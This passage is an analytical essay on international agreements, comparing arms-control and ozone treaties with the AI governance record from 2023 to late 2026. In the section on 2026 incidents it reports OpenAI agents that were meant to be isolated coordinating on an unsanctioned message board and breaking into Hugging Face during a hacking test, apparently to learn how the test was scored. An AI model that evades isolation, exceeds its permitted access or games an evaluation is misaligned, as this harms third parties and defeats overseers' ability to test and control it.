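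Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then used its veto in the Security Council to block the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, suggests that the talks had little chance of success. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, later felt certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

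Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. American officials had lost whatever hope they had for the plan by mid-1946. The history still counts slightly against the idea that governments only consider small steps, because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously discussed giving it up. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe the policymaking behind the plan as muddling through, driven by short-term aims, domestic politics and poor information, so muddling through can produce radical proposals as well as timid ones.

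### Limits that rivals could check from a distance

The race to build battleships continued for years after the First World War, and Leicht argues that it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. The Washington treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely stopped new construction for ten years. Each navy could see roughly what the others had, because a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard. It was harder to notice that a ship was a few thousand tons too heavy, and that was how navies cheated. They also began competing in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

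American, British and Soviet negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, and people in many countries already feared radioactive fallout. The talks were stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963, less than ten months after the crisis, the negotiators left underground tests out and finished the treaty in under two weeks.

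The Cuban Missile Crisis probably helped American and Soviet leaders settle for a partial test ban. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other member promised never to build any and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check its civilian nuclear material. In return, these countries got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baruch's earlier plan failed because Moscow saw it as a way to preserve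 an American lead. They say the treaty succeeded because by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained if no other country got nuclear weapons.

Inspection worked less well than the treaty's supporters hoped. Inspectors mostly checked what governments declared, and they discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Members then wrote a protocol giving inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, only nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it by the 1970s. The treaty helped limit the spread, as did American alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their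 own bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so the treaty required little more of it. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Members spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

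Inspectors might have prevented this, but microbes are much harder to inspect than plutonium. A small laboratory can grow them from a few cells and destroy them within hours, and it may have a legitimate medical reason for its equipment.

### Why the Montreal Protocol kept growing

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole, and most of the skin cancers the protocol was meant to prevent were still decades away.

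The Montreal Protocol banned members from buying the listed chemicals from non-members, and later from selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers as more countries joined, which removed the advantage of free-riding. Poor countries could wait ten years before making their first cuts, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for those cuts. These terms brought in China and India. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol.

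The Montreal Protocol was also an unusually good bargain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the cost would have been the same and the benefits still about $1.4 trillion. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the protocol therefore required less of the United States than it seems to, because the country had good reason to act anyway. The trade rules and the fund mattered mainly for getting other countries to act.

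Verification relies on national reports and atmospheric measurements. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions of the chemical had fallen again.

Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades and to ban HFC trade with non-members from 2033. Scientists expect the cuts to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Governments had struggled for decades over carbon dioxide, but they were able to agree on HFCs because they already had a working treaty, a fund, and an industry with new products to sell.

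### How two inspected agreements ended

The Iran nuclear deal had some of the strictest terms any country has accepted without losing a war. Under the terms listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, Iran dismantled more than 13,000 of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and kept 6,104. For 15 years it could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors would monitor its uranium mines for 25 years.

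The Iran nuclear deal also prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to shield Iran from the old sanctions. Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against a friendly state. Under the deal, if any party complained of serious cheating, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

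But the penalty applied only to Iran, so the deal could not penalize the United States for leaving in 2018 and restoring its own sanctions. Iran, which had mostly complied until then, began exceeding the limits in 2019. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September the European members used the penalty to restore UN sanctions. Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) finds that Iranians increasingly ask why their country has not built a bomb. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the atomic agency was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant it had never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

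New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). The two countries stopped inspections during the pandemic in 2020. Russia formally suspended them in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

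New START allowed a single five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed in 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe its limits for another year without a treaty. The United States never formally answered, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. This is partisan mutual adjustment without an agreement, and it has happened before. The first limits on strategic missiles expired in 1977 and their successor never took effect, yet both sides more or less respected them until 1986.

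The United States wanted a new treaty that included China. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, China's arsenal has nearly tripled since 2020 to just over 600 warheads and may reach 1,000 by 2030. A third power makes limits much harder to set. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can be satisfied only if China has none. China says the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first.

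On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Putin said it would not force anyone to comply. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament. In less than four years, the two largest nuclear powers went from a treaty with inspections, at least on paper, to minimal coordination.

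### What the lasting agreements have in common

All of these agreements depended at first on a few states, which made them easier to reach but made each of those states hard to replace. The Iran deal could not survive without the United States. The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have survived defections and cheating because so many other members had reasons to keep participating.

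Great powers have mostly kept the agreements that required little of them. The test ban let them go on testing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their bombs. The Washington treaty and New START limited weapons they valued, and each lasted about 15 years. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a partial exception, because it lasted 31 years before collapsing in 2019. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Downs and colleagues' argument that states sign the treaties they expect to find easy to keep.

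Most of these agreements also grew out of smaller ones. The Montreal Protocol followed a convention that required almost nothing, New START was the latest in a series that began with a freeze in 1972, and Iran had accepted an interim deal in 2013. The Baruch Plan tried to settle everything at once and failed. These cases therefore do little to refute muddling through as a method. They show that small steps can lead to larger agreements, though New START also shows that states can reverse that progress.

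### Whether deep agreement needs a crisis

Several writers on AI think that governments will accept serious limits only after something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that a crisis speeds up decisions, weakens those who would normally block them and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. It says that reform then depends on four things: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether others accept somebody's authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players want the same thing.

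Their best example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the trouble spread and could work through central banks and the G20, which already existed. Governments then replaced a weaker forum with the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. Basel III is formally soft law, but it has changed what banks do in most large economies. Poorer countries, which the crisis also hurt, had little say in the rules.

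Leicht expects many small openings for AI agreements rather than one big one. They might follow an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or a race that has become too expensive for those ahead in it. His model is the Iran deal, which dealt with one danger from one country and won broad support. Political leaders would make such deals in a hurry, so he wants experts to draft short, separable proposals in advance. He also warns that hurried leaders can do great harm, as they did in the Treaty of Versailles. Chesterman argues most strongly that agreement depends on crisis, observing that the League of Nations and the United Nations each needed a world war. But he also says that states acted swiftly at Montreal, and that the climate crisis has not led to enough swift action.

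The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case for the thesis. Defenders of the thesis can count the ozone hole as a crisis because its discovery frightened people. By that definition, governments need not wait for mass casualties, and a near miss, an alarming test, or perhaps the AI incidents of 2026 could be enough. The definition is also so broad that almost any agreement will have followed a crisis.

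Many disasters have led to little international agreement. The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A convention on industrial accidents came nine years after the Bhopal gas leak, and only about 20 countries have ratified it. An American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009, and governments still haven't agreed on binding rules on debris. Covid-19 killed millions, but governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

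Even successful coordination can be shallow. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. This was valuable because the Soviet Union had said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. But a duty to report accidents is close to minimal coordination, and the nuclear safety convention of 1994 relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The WannaCry attack of 2017, another of Chatham House's cases, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and led mainly to stronger national agencies and clearer norms.

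Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis changes how governments act, but their three detailed cases are all crises, so they cannot show how often reform happens without one. Lists of treaties that followed disasters have a similar weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 ten-year periods in various fields produced ten deep agreements, eight of them after a crisis. Such a list would include only those eight, leaving out the other two agreements and all the periods that produced none.

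| | If 20 periods had a crisis | If 80 periods had a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep agreements after a crisis** | 8 | 8 |
| **Deep agreements without one** | 2 | 2 |
| **Chance of a deep agreement after a crisis** | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance without one** | 2.5% | 10% |

Both columns list the same treaties, but a crisis makes a deep agreement 16 times as likely in one and makes no difference in the other. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require also counting the quiet periods and the crises that produced no deep agreement, which nobody seems to have done across fields.

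A weaker version of the thesis still holds. Crises can speed up agreement where negotiators have already done much of the work, as in 1963 and 2008, and where the main states suffer together. That is a good reason to prepare drafts and institutions now rather than wait for a crisis, especially when the first disaster might be too severe to recover from.

### How far nuclear history applies to AI

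Five of the eight cases concern nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about what lessons they hold for AI. Critics point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, that private companies build it, and that software is easier to hide than missiles. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison. She argues that it can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

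One difference Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear weapons and AI is how much an advantage is worth. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, so it can accept New START's limit of 1,550 without feeling less safe. Nobody has found a comparable point beyond which a better AI system stops being useful. If there is none, a great power would give up far more by accepting a limit on AI than it did under New START, and even that treaty lasted only 15 years.

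Another difference is that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city before the negotiations began, whereas people still argue about whether the worst AI dangers are real. Zaidi and Dafoe, quoted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, think radical plans were considered in the 1940s because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a sense of crisis in world affairs. AI may already meet the first condition. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the Baruch episode is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they learn more from how officials reasoned than from the failure itself.

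Boudreaux attributes that failure to Moscow's refusal to accept a plan that froze an American lead. This explanation probably applies to AI best, because it depends on rivalry rather than physics. Beijing would see an AI treaty that capped every country at its present level in much the same way if American companies were ahead when it took effect.

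## The AI record from 2023 to December 2026

States have signed dozens of texts on AI since 2023, but very few carry any penalty for ignoring them. Summit declarations require the least, and joint testing, company pledges and published reports require a little more. Only one treaty and one body of European law are meant to create legal duties. The presidents of the United States and China, the two countries that dominate frontier AI, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

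### Four summits and their declarations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Three more summits followed.

| | Governments behind the final statement | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | A shared warning and a scientific report |
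| **Seoul, May 2024** | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Company safety pledges and a plan to propose risk thresholds |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | Principles on access, openness and sustainability |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Nearly 90 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary projects on access, skills and shared tools |

The number of signatories tripled as the statements became easier to accept. In Seoul, ministers said they would work on proposals, in time for the Paris summit, for thresholds at which a model's risks should count as severe. Companies might have used such thresholds to decide when to stop. The Paris statement contained none, and US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. After declining to sign in Paris, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not commit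 anyone to limit a model.

The most useful product of Bletchley may be its scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from experts from about 30 countries. It sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, malfunction and wider risks to society. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among policy specialists in July 2026, in which some participants said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given rival governments a common vocabulary, which they would need before agreeing on anything more demanding.

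Military AI has its own summits, and fewer countries now endorse their statements. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for responsible use. At the next meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the new text. The United States and China did not sign it.

### Government institutes that test models

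After Bletchley, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of such institutes, which did not include China. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, and their first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Making test results consistent is mostly a coordination problem, since every government gains if a test in Tokyo gives the same result as one in London.

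The network has no power over companies, which generally decide whether to let an institute test a model before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute had voluntary access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The next month, a presidential order created a separate voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and did not specify whether the testing institute would have a role.

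The institutes also moved away from the word "safety" in their names in 2025. The British institute replaced it with "security", the American one dropped it, and the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. The testing continued, so the new names are better evidence of a change in political fashion than of a change in the work.

### What companies promised and what they did

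In July 2023 seven American companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models before release, protect their weights and report their limitations. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

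A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, since it might guard its weights well and have good reason to keep the details private. But if outsiders cannot tell secrecy from neglect, other companies and governments have little reason to trust the promise.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more demanding. Companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the level at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR (2025), lists 12 companies with such a policy, and none of the three Chinese signatories is among them.

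Publishing a framework is also easy, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no independent body existed to settle the dispute.

The promise to stop training has proved the hardest to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its argument, that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on, is what the weakest-link problem predicts.

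These voluntary commitments made it easier to pass binding laws, because legislators could copy a practice that companies had already developed and the companies could hardly call it unworkable. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and European law imposes similar duties. The commitments became legal duties only where a legislature already had authority over the companies.

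### A reporting framework, a treaty and a European law

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Since 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it through an OECD framework. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. Companies write their own reports and nobody checks them, so they are most useful for comparing what companies say they do.

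G7 ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their final texts from the June summit in Évian, France. The leaders were more specific about children, calling for AI systems that suit the user's age and joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. This subject was unusually easy to agree on because no G7 country expects to gain an advantage over another by exposing children to harm.

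The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first AI treaty open to countries around the world. It would require its members to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its use. Governments can exempt national security and choose how to apply the principles to private companies. These exceptions leave out much of what worries people about frontier AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty in September 2024, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and was not in force by the end of 2025.

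The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. To sell in the EU, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and those that don't can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This is the nearest thing in AI to the penalty default that Sabel and Victor recommend, because developers that don't comply can also lose a large market. But the EU's members already had a common parliament and court, so other groups of states would find the law hard to imitate. In 2026, even the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by 16 months.

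### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both by consensus. That consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel's members come from every UN region and serve for three years. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead it. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers subjects from AI's effect on jobs to links between flattering chatbots and severe mental illness. It also shows how few countries control the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and the rest of the world has about 10%.

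Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That protects the panel's reputation, but it leaves governments to decide what to do with the findings, and the forum where they are supposed to decide, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is weak. It met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says that 163 sent delegations. The meeting's main written result was a non-binding summary by the two chairs.

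In written submissions before the Dialogue in Geneva, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking is understandable, since a country with no AI industry has more to gain from chips and training than from limits on American companies. A few days before the Dialogue, the International Telecommunication Union launched a commission with priorities similar to the governments'. It includes heads of state and the chief executives of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, and will concentrate on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

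The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At the rate of progress the panel reports, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would grow about three- to sixfold between the two sessions. Some of the specialists in Tanner and colleagues' account nevertheless thought the Geneva session had given many poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract to produce results. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing institutions without creating new rules.

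### Two groupings around the rivals

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. At a conference there in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI and narrow the gap with the leading countries.

The American alternative, Pax Silica, concerns the supply of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The United States started it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including the EU and Germany, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to track and speed up shipments, beginning with a trial in Panama's ports.

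Tanner and colleagues report that some specialists had doubts about both groupings. The Chinese organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and some specialists considered it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. Several questioned what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public plan. Many of its members also worried about losing access to American models, because the US government had held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer.

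Pax Silica is about supply, and the Chinese organisation is mainly about access. Neither asks its members to limit dangerous AI, so even if both grew quickly, they would do little about an unsafe model in the United States or China. But they could make safety agreements harder to reach, because a country that depends on one side's chips or models may hesitate to support a rule the other side proposes.

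But the split is incomplete. China and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, and they kept talking to each other while they recruited partners. Some companies in other countries use Chinese and American models together.

### Washington and Beijing from May to November 2026

The United States and China had tried official talks on AI before. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced an agreement to hold them, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called "a modest deliverable" with no clear form or substance. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks then lapsed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

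Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in an interview that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described a more modest outcome, saying the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

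Officials then discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier talks on the American side. Trade officials meet often, which should help keep AI on the agenda, but they may also be tempted to exchange progress on AI safety for tariff cuts or farm exports.

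Xi visited Washington later that month. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

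The American and Chinese accounts also differ on what the dialogue is about. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the ordinary term. The difference matters because the texts don't define their subject. A dialogue on superintelligence might deal only with future systems, while one on AI could include chatbots and drones.

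Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue them but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel and sent only a working-level official to speak in Geneva. The two powers therefore disagree about both where to hold the main negotiations and what those negotiations should achieve.

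Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue by 5 December. In October the Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date and told a reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks were still pending a week later.

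The presidents met on 19 November and discussed superintelligence themselves. Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The governments may count this conversation as the November exchange. It can't have covered much technical detail, because the whole meeting lasted about an hour (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) and also dealt with trade, farming and Iran.

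The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers much more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but the two governments may disagree about whether a drone attack on a radar station is major. A human can also take part in a decision merely by approving whatever a computer recommends.

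By Downs and colleagues' measure, this understanding is probably shallow. American policy already required human judgement over the use of force, and few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because a missile looks the same from a satellite whether a person or a program chose its target. The understanding might still be valuable if it led the two militaries to explain to each other how their systems work.

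### New chip controls in the same week

Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covers chips in other countries' data centres, which Chinese companies had been renting. It took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

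Bessent told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of weapons, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Rivals can agree on one danger while competing in other areas, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear tests.

But the controls were much more substantial than the guardrails. They specify which chips and data centres they cover, companies that break them face penalties, and they took effect within days. The guardrails had no definition, deadline or penalty. In AI policy more generally, governments have been readier to restrict their rivals than themselves. The controls may also make China less willing to share its test results, because information about a model's abilities could help American officials decide what to restrict next.

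### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved governments

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

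If alarming incidents lead to agreement, something should have changed after July. The best candidate is the channel the U.S. and China added for warning each other of incidents. The Chinese account of the May summit mentioned only a dialogue, but the two governments had added the channel by September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* says the announcement came after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. Trump also moved from opposing new guardrails in September to accepting minimal ones in November.

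The timing does not prove that the break-in caused any of this. Bessent was already talking about a safety protocol in May, and G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents in June. Researchers had also been recommending an incident channel. Trump's acceptance of guardrails was limited, since he said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it.

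The response was weaker than the one to Chernobyl, after which governments made reporting nuclear accidents a legal duty. The AI channel connects only two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be serious enough to report.

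Domestic authorities went further. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The US government had also shown before the break-in that it could stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July.

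The break-in is only a weak test of the idea that crises produce agreement. It killed nobody and mainly involved one company's agents and another company's computers, so most governments did not feel directly affected. It does show that a frightening near miss was not enough to make the leading states accept limits on their own AI development within five months.

### Groundwork or display

The agreements have developed in different directions.

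| | 2023–2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China talks** | An agreement to talk, then one meeting | A new agreement to talk, then one session within trade talks | Mostly repetition, plus an incident channel |
| **Human control of weapons** | Nuclear weapons only | All military decisions, on Bessent's account | Wider but vaguer |
| **Company safety frameworks** | Voluntary | Legally required in the EU and California | Deeper |
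| **Global forums** | Both powers supported each other's UN resolutions | The United States voted against the UN panel, and each power led a separate grouping | Partly splitting |

Agreements between the two powers have mostly repeated earlier ones, and coordination has deepened most clearly within the EU and individual countries. The two new groupings make a split into blocs more likely, but neither yet offers its members enough to force them to choose between the two.

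People who consider these steps useful groundwork do not expect a grand bargain. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework between the two powers "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps where they share a risk. Her examples include exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises, agreed terminology and a channel for incidents. The governments have now announced the channel, and Bessent expected the exchanges on testing to take place. The scholar also warns that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A phone call could prevent that mistake without requiring either side to give up chips.

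Frequent meetings between officials may also make cooperation depend less on whether the two presidents get along. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and military communication as an attempt to make stability last. The earlier talks are a reason for caution, because they also began with a presidential agreement but stopped after one meeting.

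The argument that this coordination is for show rests on how little the participants have given up. No government has made an international commitment to delay a model, admit inspectors or accept a limit on computing power. Leaders can announce the same dialogue more than once and get credit each time. Declarations with nearly 90 signatures may also reduce the pressure for stronger agreements.

Both readings fit parts of the record. The groundwork reading is convincing for the scientific reports, the testing institutes and the company frameworks, because others have already built on them. It is much weaker for the understandings between the United States and China, which have produced little that outsiders can observe.

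American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement for the Cold War hotline on 20 June 1963 and attached a list of the cables, routes and machines it would use. The hotline was working ten weeks later. By 5 December 2026, the AI channel was also ten weeks old, but the two governments had not publicly named an office to answer warnings, listed the incidents that would require a warning, or reported a test message. They may have made arrangements in private.

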